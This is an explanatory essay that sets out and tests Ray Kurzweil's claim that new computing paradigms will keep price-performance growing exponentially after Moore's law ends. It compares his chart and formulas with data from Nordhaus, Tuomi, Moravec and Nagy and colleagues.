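# Kurzweil's argument that new computing paradigms will outlast Moore's law

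## What did Kurzweil say would happen when Moore's law ended?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, has argued since the 1990s that computing will keep getting exponentially cheaper after Moore's law ends. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on an integrated circuit doubles at a regular interval, about every two years since 1975. Kurzweil agreed with the engineers who expected that doubling to stop. But he regarded the integrated circuit as only the fifth technology to sustain the growth of computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors, and he expected a sixth to continue it.

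### What Moore's law counts, and why it has a limit

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a complete electronic circuit on a flat piece of silicon. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares making one to printing. Machines project patterns of light onto a thin silicon wafer, while gases deposit material in some places and etch it away in others. This process forms transistors (tiny electrical switches), resistors and other components without anyone placing them by hand. Printing a chip takes the same time however many components it holds, so manufacturers benefit from fitting in more.

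In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a graph of the growth in the number of components on a chip. Its four data points were 8 components in 1962, 16 in 1963, 32 in 1964 and 64 in 1965. Moore projected that the yearly doubling would continue for ten years, and it did. The doubling time later lengthened to about two years. Because a chip is flat, doubling the components in a given area means shrinking each one to about 71% of its previous width (1 divided by the square root of 2). After 25 doublings, the components are about 5,800 times narrower, and the same area holds more than 33 million times as many.

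Silicon is made of atoms, so the features on a chip can't keep shrinking forever. Brooks compares the signal in a digital circuit to a pile of sand. The circuit only has to detect whether there is a pile, so engineers can keep halving it without losing the signal until a single grain remains. A feature 5 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide spans only about 20 silicon atoms, and much below that size, quantum effects disrupt the material's ordinary behaviour.

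### Price-performance, logarithmic charts and S-curves

Kurzweil's argument is about price-performance, the computing speed that a given sum of money buys, whereas Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip. He measures price-performance as calculations per second per 1,000 constant dollars (dollars adjusted for inflation), so a machine that performs a million calculations per second and costs $10,000 scores 100,000. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, preferred this measure because it also reflects design improvements that don't depend on smaller transistors, such as parallel processing. Any machine that calculates has a speed and a price, so he can also put a century of different machines on one chart, including those without chips.

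Charts of this kind use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor. On Moore's graph, for example, the mark 3 stood for 2³, or 8, components and the mark 13 for 8,192. Exponential growth, which multiplies a quantity by a constant factor in each equal stretch of time, appears as a straight line. An upward bend means growth faster than exponential, as the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) explained under his own chart of computers since 1900 in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*. Kurzweil found such a bend when he plotted 49 machines of the twentieth century. He estimated that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He called this double exponential growth, in which the exponential rate itself grows exponentially.

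Kurzweil uses "paradigm" to mean one method of building computers. His electromechanical paradigm begins with the punched-card tabulator of the 1890 US census, which was a computer only in a loose sense. According to *The Progress of Computing*, a history of the subject, it could count people in categories, at about one card every two seconds, but could not subtract, multiply or divide. Relays are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. Vacuum tubes switch a current of electrons inside an airless glass bulb, and transistors do the same in a solid piece of semiconductor. Manufacturers first made transistors one at a time, which is why these are called "discrete"; the integrated circuit put many of them on one chip.

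Kurzweil holds that each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens towards a ceiling. When several S-curves follow one another, each starting below the previous ceiling and ending above it, the overall curve they trace is called the envelope. If every new paradigm had a ceiling a thousand times higher than the one before and took twenty years to reach it, the envelope would climb along a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with a ripple at each change of paradigm. If each paradigm took less time than the one before, the envelope would bend upward.

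### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains the growth by his law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including biological evolution and technology, improve exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. For example, engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by the time of *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004), they used computers that worked out many details of the next generation's design. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, which makes it more cost-effective still.

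In the 2001 essay he turned this into a small mathematical model. Let V be price-performance and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V:

V = C₁·W

dW/dt = C₂·V = C₁·C₂·W

Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to its current amount, so W and V both grow exponentially. To match the faster growth he saw in his data, Kurzweil multiplies that rate by N, the total spending on computation, and lets N grow exponentially too. Solving the new equation gives a double exponential, but the formula he printed as the solution reduces to a constant raised to the power t², which grows more slowly.

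Kurzweil's model represents knowledge of how to build computers as a single quantity that grows without limit. It does not include paradigms, so it does not show why growth should continue after one technology is exhausted. For that he needs a separate claim, paradigm succession, which holds that a new paradigm takes over whenever the old one nears its limit, so overall growth continues.

### The forecast of 2001

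Kurzweil wrote in a 2001 essay that Moore's law would end "no later than the year 2019", about sixty years after the first integrated circuits, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide. In *The Singularity*, a talk from the same period, he agreed with an estimate that the end was about 12 years away. In the essay, he did not expect computing's exponential growth to end at the same time. He thought it "obvious" that the sixth computing paradigm would build circuits in three dimensions, like those in the brain, and he named carbon nanotubes among several candidate technologies.

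He also gave dates for the growth that would follow. He estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 calculations per second per connection). He predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, though elsewhere in the same essay he put the date around 2020. By about 2049, the same sum would buy the capacity of ten billion brains. A ten-billionfold gain in 26 years means a doubling roughly every nine months, so Kurzweil was forecasting that growth would speed up after Moore's law ended.

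His figures also change units in 2000. From then on, they count the simple calculations that a neural network performs at its connections, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. He estimated that this difference equaled about six years of progress. Any comparison of the forecast with ordinary processor speeds has to account for it.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast is part of a wider claim about what he calls the Singularity, a future period in which technological change becomes so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life. He argues that the Singularity requires both enough computing power and software that lets machines match human intelligence.

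### The argument in premises

Put together from the 2001 essay and the 2004 statement, the case that growth will outlast the chip runs as follows.

1. Each paradigm follows an S-curve. This is a historical generalisation about earlier ways of building computers. For the integrated circuit it also has a physical basis, the size of atoms.
2. Four handovers have already happened: from electromechanical machines to relays, from relays to vacuum tubes, from tubes to discrete transistors, and from discrete transistors to integrated circuits. This premise is historical as well.
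3. When a paradigm approaches its limit, pressure builds for a replacement and money flows into research on one. This is a causal claim, and it is meant to explain why the handovers happened.
4. A successor to the flat chip exists, at least in the laboratory. In 2001 that was a statement about the present with a prediction inside it, namely that manufacturers would be able to make the thing cheaply and in quantity.
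5. Therefore a new paradigm will replace the integrated circuit, and price-performance will go on growing exponentially. This is the prediction that the other four support.

The historical premises alone support an induction from only four cases. The argument therefore relies heavily on the causal premise, which gives a reason to expect a fifth handover beyond the fact that four have already happened. Kurzweil's evidence for that premise in 2004 was the money already going into three-dimensional molecular computing, when he thought flat chips had at least a decade left. He added that the next technology is generally in use in some niche before the old one reaches its limit. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller and still hold the vacuum, and by about 1960 transistors had a strong market in portable radios. This is the only one of the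 four handovers he describes in the 2004 statement.

Kurzweil's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises alone, even if they are all true. Research money may produce a successor late, or one whose limit is hardly higher than the old one's. Computers would then keep improving, but the overall growth curve would flatten for a time. Kurzweil predicts the pace of growth as well as its direction, so his prediction depends on when the successor arrives and how much better it is.

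Kurzweil anticipated a more general objection, that exponential growth always exhausts some resource. Rabbits in a new habitat, for example, multiply until they run out of food and space. He replied that an evolutionary process draws on relatively unbounded resources: the tools each stage provides for the next, and the variety in its surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepted that matter and energy can support only a limited amount of computation, but his models put that limit beyond the 21st century.

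### From Moravec to *The Singularity Is Near*

Before Kurzweil made his case, Moravec had extended the trend to machines older than the chip. He worked on robot vision and wanted to know when computers would be powerful enough to do the work of a nervous system. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in 1974 he charted the price of a transistor, which had fallen from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. In the mid-1980s he plotted the historical fall in the cost of computing and predicted that by about 2020 or 2030 a $10,000 computer would perform 10 trillion operations per second, his estimate for the whole brain. He published the plot in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988).

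A decade later Moravec had added data and raised his estimate for the brain tenfold. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) gave doubling times of two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) also answered engineers who expected progress in chips to end. He recalled that in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip measured about 3 micrometres, experienced people wrote many articles listing reasons why the shrinking would soon stop. Progress sped up instead. Research laboratories had had solutions for years, and companies spent heavily to bring them into production once the need became acute. He thought the warnings of 1996 would also prove wrong, and pointed to new kinds of device "waiting on lab benches to step in should the leader fall".

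This comes close to Kurzweil's causal premise, and it appeared three years before his essay. But in the episode Moravec relied on, chipmakers in the 1970s got past a supposed limit of the flat silicon chip without replacing it with another technology, which is evidence that engineers announce limits too early. Moravec did not need a sixth paradigm either. He expected existing techniques to last another decade, with quantum devices gradually joining them on the chip, and he thought humanlike robots would probably arrive without help from molecular computers. Kurzweil makes the bolder claim that the limit is real this time and that growth will get past it through a change of technology.

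Kurzweil had reached part of this position by June 1995, in a talk later published in *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001). He traced the trend from the 1890 census machines through relays, tubes and transistors to chips, and proposed building chips upward in layers. But he used different terms, calling the whole century of growth "Moore's law", stating it as a doubling every 18 months, and describing the chart as "an essentially straight line". He said new technologies would keep Moore's law going for a very long time.

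*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) introduced the law of accelerating returns under that name. By the 2001 essay, Kurzweil described the growth in computing as a curve instead of a straight line, and used "Moore's law" only for the part of the curve due to integrated circuits. These terms let him forecast in the same passage that Moore's law would end and that the growth would continue, which would have been a contradiction in the terms of 1995.

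Kurzweil (2005) made the argument at greatest length in *The Singularity Is Near*. The second chapter covers Moore's law, the life cycle of a technology and the fifth paradigm, and the third opens with the sixth, which he now calls three-dimensional molecular computing. A later chapter addresses the objection that exponential trends do not last forever. Moravec was one of the experts who reviewed the book's scientific content before publication, and the sources for its chart of computing since 1900, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, include his file of computer data and his book *Mind Children*.

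## How was the chart of five paradigms built, and do independent data agree with it?

Kurzweil's evidence that computing kept improving through four changes of technology is a chart in his 2001 essay. It plots 49 machines that he calls "famous calculators and computers". Those he mentions range from the punched-card equipment of the 1890 census to the personal computer on which he dictated the essay. They include a relay machine for wartime codebreaking, the vacuum-tube computer that the broadcaster CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, and the transistor machines of the first space launches.

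### What a list of famous machines can show

Some computers became famous because they were the fastest of their day at any price, and others because they were cheap enough for people to have at home. The two kinds differ greatly in speed per dollar. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007, a revised version of *The Progress of Computing*) compares IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer, which had a list price of $50 million in 2002, with a Dell personal computer of 2004. The supercomputer cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed. That is a difference of about 1.5 powers of ten, while Kurzweil's chart covers more than 14, so a different choice of machines could not create or hide the overall rise. It could change the slope over ten or twenty years, though, and the claim that doubling times keep shrinking depends on the slopes over such periods.

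Speeds are also hard to compare over a century. According to Nordhaus, virtually all commercial machines only added until the Second World War. To rate them against later computers, he had to assume that a clerk would multiply on them by adding repeatedly. The rated speed of an early calculator is therefore partly an estimate of how fast it would have done a task it wasn't used for.

### The fitted formula

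Kurzweil gives a formula that he says matches the twentieth-century data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In the essay, "A13" stands where the year belongs, apparently a spreadsheet cell reference that nobody removed.

For 1900, the inner exponent is 0, so the bracket (20.40/6.00, or 3.4) becomes 1 and the power of ten is 6.00 − 11.00 = −5. The formula therefore gives 0.00001 calculations per second for a thousand dollars, or one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000, the inner exponent is 1 and the power of ten is 20.40 − 11.00 = 9.4, so the formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second. For 1950, it gives a little over one calculation per second.

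The doubling time depends on how fast the exponent of 10 rises. The first part of the exponent, 6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100), grows by a constant 1.22% a year (the natural logarithm of 3.4, divided by 100). Price-performance doubles each time the exponent rises by 0.301, because 10^0.301 is about 2.

- In 1950 the first part is 11.06. It rises by 0.135 a year, so a doubling takes 0.301/0.135, or 2.2 years.
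- In 2000 the first part is 20.40. It rises by 0.250 a year, so a doubling takes 1.2 years.

The same calculation gives a doubling time of 4.1 years for 1900. Averaged over the periods Kurzweil describes in words, the formula agrees fairly well with his figures, giving 2.8 years for 1910 to 1950, where he has three, and 2.0 years for 1950 to 1966, where he has two. But he also wrote in 2001 that price-performance was "now doubling every year", a pace the formula does not reach until about 2015.

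The correct solution of Kurzweil's mathematical model has the same shape as this formula, so comparing the two tests his explanation. The 1.22% in the fitted formula corresponds to the yearly growth rate of N, the model's term for total spending on computation. At that rate, spending would have doubled about every 57 years. Nordhaus's figures for the United States suggest much faster growth. Computers, software and office equipment rose from 0.1% of the country's capital stock in 1945 to 2.3% in 2000, a 23-fold increase in the share alone. If spending drove progress in the way the model assumes, the chart should bend upward far more sharply than it does.

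The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. The formula has three adjustable constants, so its curve can pass exactly through any three evenly spaced points whose rise gets steeper. A technology that hardly improved until some date and then improved at a steady fast rate would also produce such points. Testing whether progress sped up smoothly requires data on the machines between those points.

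### Tuomi's objections and Kurzweil's reply

The innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, argued that Moore's law had no end in sight "simply because it never accurately described developments in microelectronics". In his account, people kept redefining the law. In 1965 Moore counted the components on the chips that cost least to make per component, but by 1975 he was counting those on the most complex chips available. By the 1990s many people took the law to mean that computing power at a fixed cost doubled every 18 months. Tuomi thought this let people pick the data that suited them.

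His best example is Moore's own 1975 update. Moore calculated that since 1959 chips had become about 20 times larger and their components were packed about 32 times more densely, which together explain a 640-fold increase in components per chip. His 1965 forecast required about 65,000 components by 1975, and he attributed the missing factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". But his latest data point was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components and then did his calculations as if it had 64,000. Intel did not introduce a 64-kilobit device until 1979.

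This criticism doesn't apply directly to Kurzweil, whose chart does not count components. Nordhaus gives a reason to prefer Kurzweil's measure, because he found that computing power grew 18 percentage points a year faster from 1982 to 2001 than Moore's law would indicate. But in 2003 Tuomi examined Kurzweil's chart in the same way. He disputed the price entered for the IBM 7090, a transistor mainframe, and objected that the chart placed the engine designed by the English inventor Charles Babbage half a century too late. He also pointed out that computers rarely reached their rated speed in use, and questioned the price indexes used to estimate how fast computing gets cheaper. Kurzweil replied in writing the same year.

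In part of his reply, Kurzweil corrected Tuomi's arithmetic for doubling times. Mistakes are easy to make here because "50% a year" has at least three meanings. A price that falls by 50% a year halves in one year. A speed that grows by 50% a year takes 1.7 years to double. Economists often use logarithmic rates, which treat growth as continuous, and at a logarithmic rate of 50% a year a quantity doubles in 1.4 years. In *The Pessimist*, a short commentary on Tuomi's paper, the economist Arnold Kling concluded from the paper that the doubling time was perhaps closer to three years than to 18 months, and noted that the difference mattered greatly for forecasts like Kurzweil's. Over the 22 years from 2001 to 2023, a quantity that doubles every three years grows about 160-fold, while one that doubles every 1.2 years grows more than 300,000-fold.

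Much of the disagreement about doubling times comes from the choice of price index. Nordhaus compared several indexes, all adjusted for general inflation and stated as logarithmic rates. The US government's index for computers and peripheral equipment fell by 18.7% a year between 1969 and 2004, halving every 3.7 years. Its index for personal computers fell by 28.6% a year between 1990 and 2004, halving every 2.4 years. Nordhaus's own measure, the cost of a given amount of computation, fell by 50.7% a year between 1969 and 2005, halving every 1.4 years. Kling's three years lies between the two government figures.

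Nordhaus offers two reasons for the gap. The official indexes start from the prices of a computer's components and don't directly measure its performance. Buyers also pay for much besides calculation. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The performance measure is the right one for Kurzweil's purposes, since his claim is about calculations per dollar. Tuomi's doubts about price indexes therefore don't undermine the chart, but they do count against reading it as a measure of how much more useful a computer becomes each year.

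The disputed price of the IBM 7090 matters least. Even an error of a factor of two would move only one of the 49 points, by 0.3 powers of ten, or about two years of progress around 1960. The objection about rated speed has some force. If all machines fell short of their ratings by the same proportion, every point would move down equally without changing the growth rate, so the shortfall matters only if it changed over time. Nordhaus found signs that it did, or at least that ratings and practical tests diverged. Between 1992 and 2002, his measure of speed per dollar grew at a logarithmic rate of 62% a year, while scores per dollar on WorldBench, a test of everyday tasks on personal computers, grew by 52% a year. The doubling time is 1.1 years at the first rate and 1.3 years at the second.

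Babbage's engine is the most damaging of the four because the chart has few early machines. Babbage died without building either of his engines, so the engine's speed and price can only be estimated from its design. A machine that lies exactly on Kurzweil's curve in 1900 would be about 560 times above it if moved back to 1850, because the curve rises by that factor in between. With the engine at its proper date, the earliest part of the record looks flatter, and the rapid growth begins later.

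### Nordhaus and the break of the 1940s

Nordhaus assembled data on 253 devices, five times as many as Kurzweil. One unit of computing power in his index is the speed of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. No single test suits both an adding machine and a Pentium, so he linked several. He used addition time for the oldest machines, formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and word length for computers from the 1940s to about 1975, and modern benchmark programs after that. He also estimated the cost of owning and running each machine, with 2,000 hours of use a year.

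Linking tests in this way could accumulate error over a gain of several hundred billion times, so Nordhaus checked the result directly. The economist Ray Fair ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a 1.7 GHz Dell. Based on those timings and Moravec's formula, the machine was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as a person working by hand, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ in the linked index.

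Nordhaus's data are not entirely independent of Kurzweil's. Nordhaus used Moravec's performance formula and some of his estimates, and Kurzweil later drew on Moravec's file of computer data for his chart. But their results differ a great deal. Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of the price of computing and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after. The table compares the rates he found with the average doubling times implied by Kurzweil's formula for the same periods.

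| Period | Yearly fall in price, Nordhaus (logarithmic) | Time for price to halve, Nordhaus | Doubling time in Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years | 3.1 years (from 1900) |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
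| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

The times in Kurzweil's column shorten steadily. Nordhaus's column shows almost no progress at first, then very fast progress, then three slower decades, then another speed-up. His statistical test put the first break at 1944, though the data could not distinguish that year from the years around it. The rate before 1945 is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. His other estimates for that period are somewhat higher, at around 3% a year, which he thought was close to the average for the whole economy.

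A 1946 competition in Tokyo shows how little machines had gained over manual calculation by then. The US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan faced a champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry. In the addition contest, the abacus user took an average of 75 seconds to add fifty numbers, and the calculator operator took 120. The abacus user won four of the five contests.

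The gap between the two accounts is widest in the early decades, and some arithmetic suggests that Kurzweil's curve starts too low. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with one of its adding machines worked about six times as fast as a clerk without one. Nordhaus estimates that a computer rated at one million instructions per second is about 150 million times as fast as manual calculation, so the Burroughs machine corresponds to about 0.04 instructions per second. A machine that slow would have to cost about $800,000 in constant dollars to lie on Kurzweil's curve in 1909. But manufacturers produced some 120,000 calculating machines between 1901 and 1910 and 780,000 in the next decade, and the clerks in the Burroughs report earned eight dollars a week. The conversion is rough, but even if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the price is far too high for an office adding machine.

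Ordinary calculators must therefore have been far above the curve. Because the chart begins with an expensive design that nobody had built and leaves out most of the machines that offices were buying, it shows much more progress before the war than buyers experienced.

Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same early machine sometimes differed by a factor of three. Errors of that size can't explain the break, because the median machine in his data had 18 times the power of manual calculation in 1900–1939, about 1,700 times in the 1940s and about 118,000 times in the 1950s.

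The blog post *moores law over 125 years* (2023), which accompanies a later version of the chart, says that the Great Depression and the World Wars made no meaningful difference to the long-term trajectory, and that computation tends to follow a "pure exponential". Nordhaus's data contradict this for the Second World War, when progress went from slow to fast. He attributes the change to the arrival, within a few years, of stored programs, relays, vacuum tubes and eventually the transistor.

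### Koh and Magee, and Nagy and colleagues

Koh and Magee (2006) organised their data by what a technology does instead of how it works. A series on information storage, for example, can cover successive kinds of storage device, as long as each can be rated on the same scale. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites this work among the evidence that performance improves at a constant yearly rate over the long term. On this view, the short S-curves visible in the data are parts of a noisy exponential. The 2020 paper defines long-term progress using only devices that outperformed everything before them.

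It also cites Nordhaus in support of constant rates. That is hard to reconcile with his study, in which rates range from almost zero before 1945 to 74% a year after 1985. His figures average about 19% a year over the whole period since 1850, but the rate was higher than that in every decade after 1945 and far lower throughout the century before.

Béla Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether the data that Koh and Magee had gathered showed exponential growth. They analysed six historical trends in information storage, transmission and computation, five of which start in the nineteenth century. In all six, progress was faster than exponential, with shrinking doubling times, and the difference from exponential growth was statistically significant. The computer scientist Jim Gray had already written in *What Next?* (1999)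 that progress over a century of information technology "seems to be accelerating".

Nagy and colleagues support Kurzweil against the idea of one constant rate. They also find the upward bend in storage and bandwidth, so it is not peculiar to his 49 machines. Whether they support his smooth curve is less clear, because a plain exponential fails whether growth accelerates gradually or suddenly. A test would also reject the exponential for Nordhaus's computing figures, which show two abrupt accelerations with a long slowdown between them. Nordhaus's decade-by-decade method would turn even a smooth acceleration into a series of steps, but those steps would all go up. A smooth upward bend therefore can't produce the fall in his results from 45% a year after 1945 to 22% a year after 1975.

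Growth that is faster than exponential can also reach infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity, if the doubling time shrinks quickly enough. *Going Beyond Moore's Law* (2011), a blog post about the paper, stresses that Nagy and colleagues meant a singularity in this mathematical sense and not the transformation of human life that Kurzweil describes. No real quantity becomes infinite, so such a trend has to break down before that date. Kurzweil's formula avoids this difficulty because it gives a finite value for every year. But while Kurzweil took the evidence of acceleration as a reason for confidence, Nagy and colleagues concluded that the same acceleration raises questions about whether past trends in information technology are sustainable.

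### Growth across the four handovers

Paradigm succession requires not only a rising curve but also continued growth while one technology replaced another, so the timing of the replacements matters. In Nordhaus's data, electromechanical machines date from 1902 to 1950, relay machines from 1939 to 1944, vacuum-tube machines from 1942 to 1961, transistor machines from 1956 to 1979, and microprocessors (whole processors on a single chip) from 1971 onward. Nordhaus's list of technologies differs a little from Kurzweil's, which includes integrated circuits from about 1958.

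The changes from electromechanical machines to relays and from relays to tubes both happened within a few years of the break in the 1940s. There had been hardly any fast growth before then, so these changes were part of its beginning and don't show it continuing from one technology to the next. Relays led only very briefly, and tube machines overlapped with them almost from the start, so a complete S-curve for relays is hard to find in five years of data. Only the two later changes fall within the period of sustained rapid growth.

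Growth was steady through the change from tubes to transistors. Nordhaus's rate went from 45.1% a year in the decade after 1945 to 42.5% in the decade after 1955, a difference well within the statistical error. As chips replaced discrete transistors, the rate fell to 36.3% and then to 21.6%, when prices took more than three years to halve. The second drop is of borderline statistical significance. Nordhaus's alternative method places the slowdown somewhat earlier, across the 1960s and 1970s. He could not settle its timing or its cause, so the data do not show that the change of technology was responsible. Even in the worst decade after the war, the price of computing fell far faster than in any decade before the war.

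The later acceleration did not come with a new paradigm. After 1985, when the microprocessor was already 14 years old, prices began to fall by 74% a year. Nordhaus noted that the enormous gains of the three decades before he wrote came from improving one underlying technology, which still used the stored-program organisation of 1946 and hardware descended from Intel's first microprocessor of 1971. Kurzweil could answer that a paradigm is supposed to speed up in the middle of its S-curve, and the microprocessor may have been doing that. In that case, the high rates of the 1990s, from which he projected ever shorter doubling times, may reflect the steep part of one curve and not the overall trend across paradigms.

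## Why would a new technology take over just as the old one reaches its limit?

Nordhaus's data show that growth continued while transistors replaced vacuum tubes and chips replaced discrete transistors. To forecast that it will also continue after the chip, Kurzweil needs a cause that operated during those changes and still does. He gives three: better computers help engineers design the next generation, success attracts money, and an approaching limit creates "research pressure" for a successor.

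### Tools, money and research pressure

The first two causes are the feedback loops in Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, one involving tools and the other money. In *The Intelligent Universe*, an online talk from Edge, he uses the money loop to explain why doubling times have shrunk.

Lower prices can fund further investment only if they increase total spending. If the price of a calculation halves, people must buy more than twice as many for manufacturers to have extra money to invest. Computing seems to have met this condition for most of the period since 1945, because computers took up a growing share of US capital while their price fell steeply.

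Both loops operate inside a single technology, and neither explains why another would replace it. Kurzweil (2006) uses research pressure to explain why transistors moved into computers once the shrinking of vacuum tubes had "hit a wall", and why research on three-dimensional molecular computing was increasing as people discussed the limit of the chip.

### When S-curves add up to an exponential

Suppose that research pressure always does produce a successor. Whether growth keeps its old pace then depends on how many years pass between one technology and the next, and on how much higher the new ceiling is. The logistic curve, a standard formula for an S-curve, makes this exact:

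level at time t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and m is the year the curve reaches half its ceiling. In a chain of these curves, each has a ceiling g times higher than the one before and a midpoint T years later. The envelope is the sum of the curves. On a logarithmic chart, it lies close to the curve of the best technology available at each date, because the largest curve makes up most of the sum.

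Moving forward T years puts every curve where its predecessor was, at g times the height. The sum therefore grows by a factor of g every T years, which gives

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. If each ceiling is 1,000 times higher than the last and a new technology comes every 20 years, the doubling time is 20 × 0.693 / 6.908, or 2 years. If every handover takes ten years longer, it becomes 3 years. If the handovers come on time but each ceiling is only 30 times higher, it is about 4 years. With both disappointments together it is about 6.

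A single late transition does less harm. If one successor arrives ten years late and growth then resumes at its old rate, computing per dollar reaches every later level ten years late. With a two-year doubling time, buyers would get about 1/32 as much computing for their money as they would have without the delay.

The pace also varies within each cycle. The table shows one handover in which the ceiling rises a thousandfold and the midpoints are 20 years apart. The early growth rate, r, is 0.7, so a young technology doubles about once a year. All levels are in units of the old technology's ceiling.

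| Year | Old technology | New technology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0008 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 29 | 30 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 500 | 501 |

The total doubles about twice in the first ten years and eight times in the next ten. A forecaster with data from only the second decade would estimate a doubling time of 15 months, but the envelope's doubling time is two years.

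Each curve also has to be steeper than the envelope it helps to form. In this example, a young technology must grow by more than 41% a year. If it grew more slowly, the formula would put it ahead of the old technology at every date, and there would be no handover.

Kurzweil expected a ten-billionfold gain between 2023 and 2049. If each new paradigm raises the ceiling a thousandfold, that gain would require a new one about every eight years. A single paradigm would be enough only if it raised the ceiling ten-billionfold.

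S-curves can produce a double exponential only if the ceilings rise by growing factors or the handovers come faster and faster. Kurzweil wrote in a 2001 essay that, for technology as a whole, the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade. If computing followed that rule with a constant g, the number of paradigms passed would grow exponentially, and price-performance would follow a double exponential. But the exponent would then rise by about 7% a year, whereas in the formula Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines it rises by 1.2%. At 1.2%, the time between handovers would halve only about every 57 years. The integrated circuit also doesn't fit a pattern of paradigms getting shorter, since by Kurzweil's reckoning it would last sixty years, longer than relays, tubes and discrete transistors combined.

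### What the 2001 equations leave out

Kurzweil's mathematical model contains the loops for tools and money. If W is the knowledge of how to build computers, n is the growth rate of spending and a combines the model's constants, the model amounts to

dW/dt = a·e^(nt)·W

Dividing both sides by W gives the proportional growth rate of knowledge, a·e^(nt), which itself grows exponentially. Adding up that rate from the start to time t gives

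W = W₀·exp[(a/n)·(e^(nt) − 1)]

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and exp[x] means e^x. This is a double exponential, because time appears in the exponent of an exponent. The formula that Kurzweil printed for price-performance, V, grows more slowly:

V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t)

Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so his formula equals Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). Its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, while the growth rate of a double exponential rises by a fixed percentage.

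The difference becomes large only after some decades. If a t² curve grows as fast as Kurzweil's fitted formula in both 1900 and 2000, and the two start from the same level in 2000, the t² curve is about 250 times lower by 2049 and 15 powers of ten lower by 2100. The slip does not affect his forecasts, whose dates agree with the fitted formula, but it means that the essay's algebra does not produce the curve it was meant to explain.

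Another defect is that the equations define knowledge, W, as whatever has accumulated since time zero, so W starts at zero. Without knowledge there is no computing power to produce more of it, so W stays at zero.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, corrects both faults. Kurzweil rewrote the model as differential equations, included a starting stock of knowledge, and correctly derived a double exponential.

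He then derived the same kind of curve in another way, from a network effect. He argued that the value of a network with n members is proportional to n × log n, and added a corresponding term to the growth of knowledge:

dW/dt = W + W·ln W

He gave the solution as exp(e^t). The exact solution, exp(e^t − 1), is smaller by a constant factor of about 2.7 but is still a double exponential. The two derivations rely on different causes, since the network version needs no growth in spending. Kurzweil also considered steeper rules, such as dW/dt = W², which make knowledge infinite at a definite date. He rejected them because matter and energy are apparently finite and because the trends so far match a double exponential. Because he chose the growth rule partly to fit the data, its fit to the same data can't confirm it.

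The appendix still contains no ceilings. For comparison, Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives an equation for knowledge that has one:

dX/dt = r·(K − X)·X

Here K is the most that anyone could ever know. Knowledge X grows exponentially at first, but when it reaches 90% of K, its proportional growth rate has fallen to a tenth of the initial value. The same equation can describe a single way of building computers, with K as its physical limit, but nothing in the equation raises K. The claim that a new paradigm will take over is a claim about when K rises and by how much. These are the T and g of the chain of S-curves, and neither appears in Kurzweil's equations.

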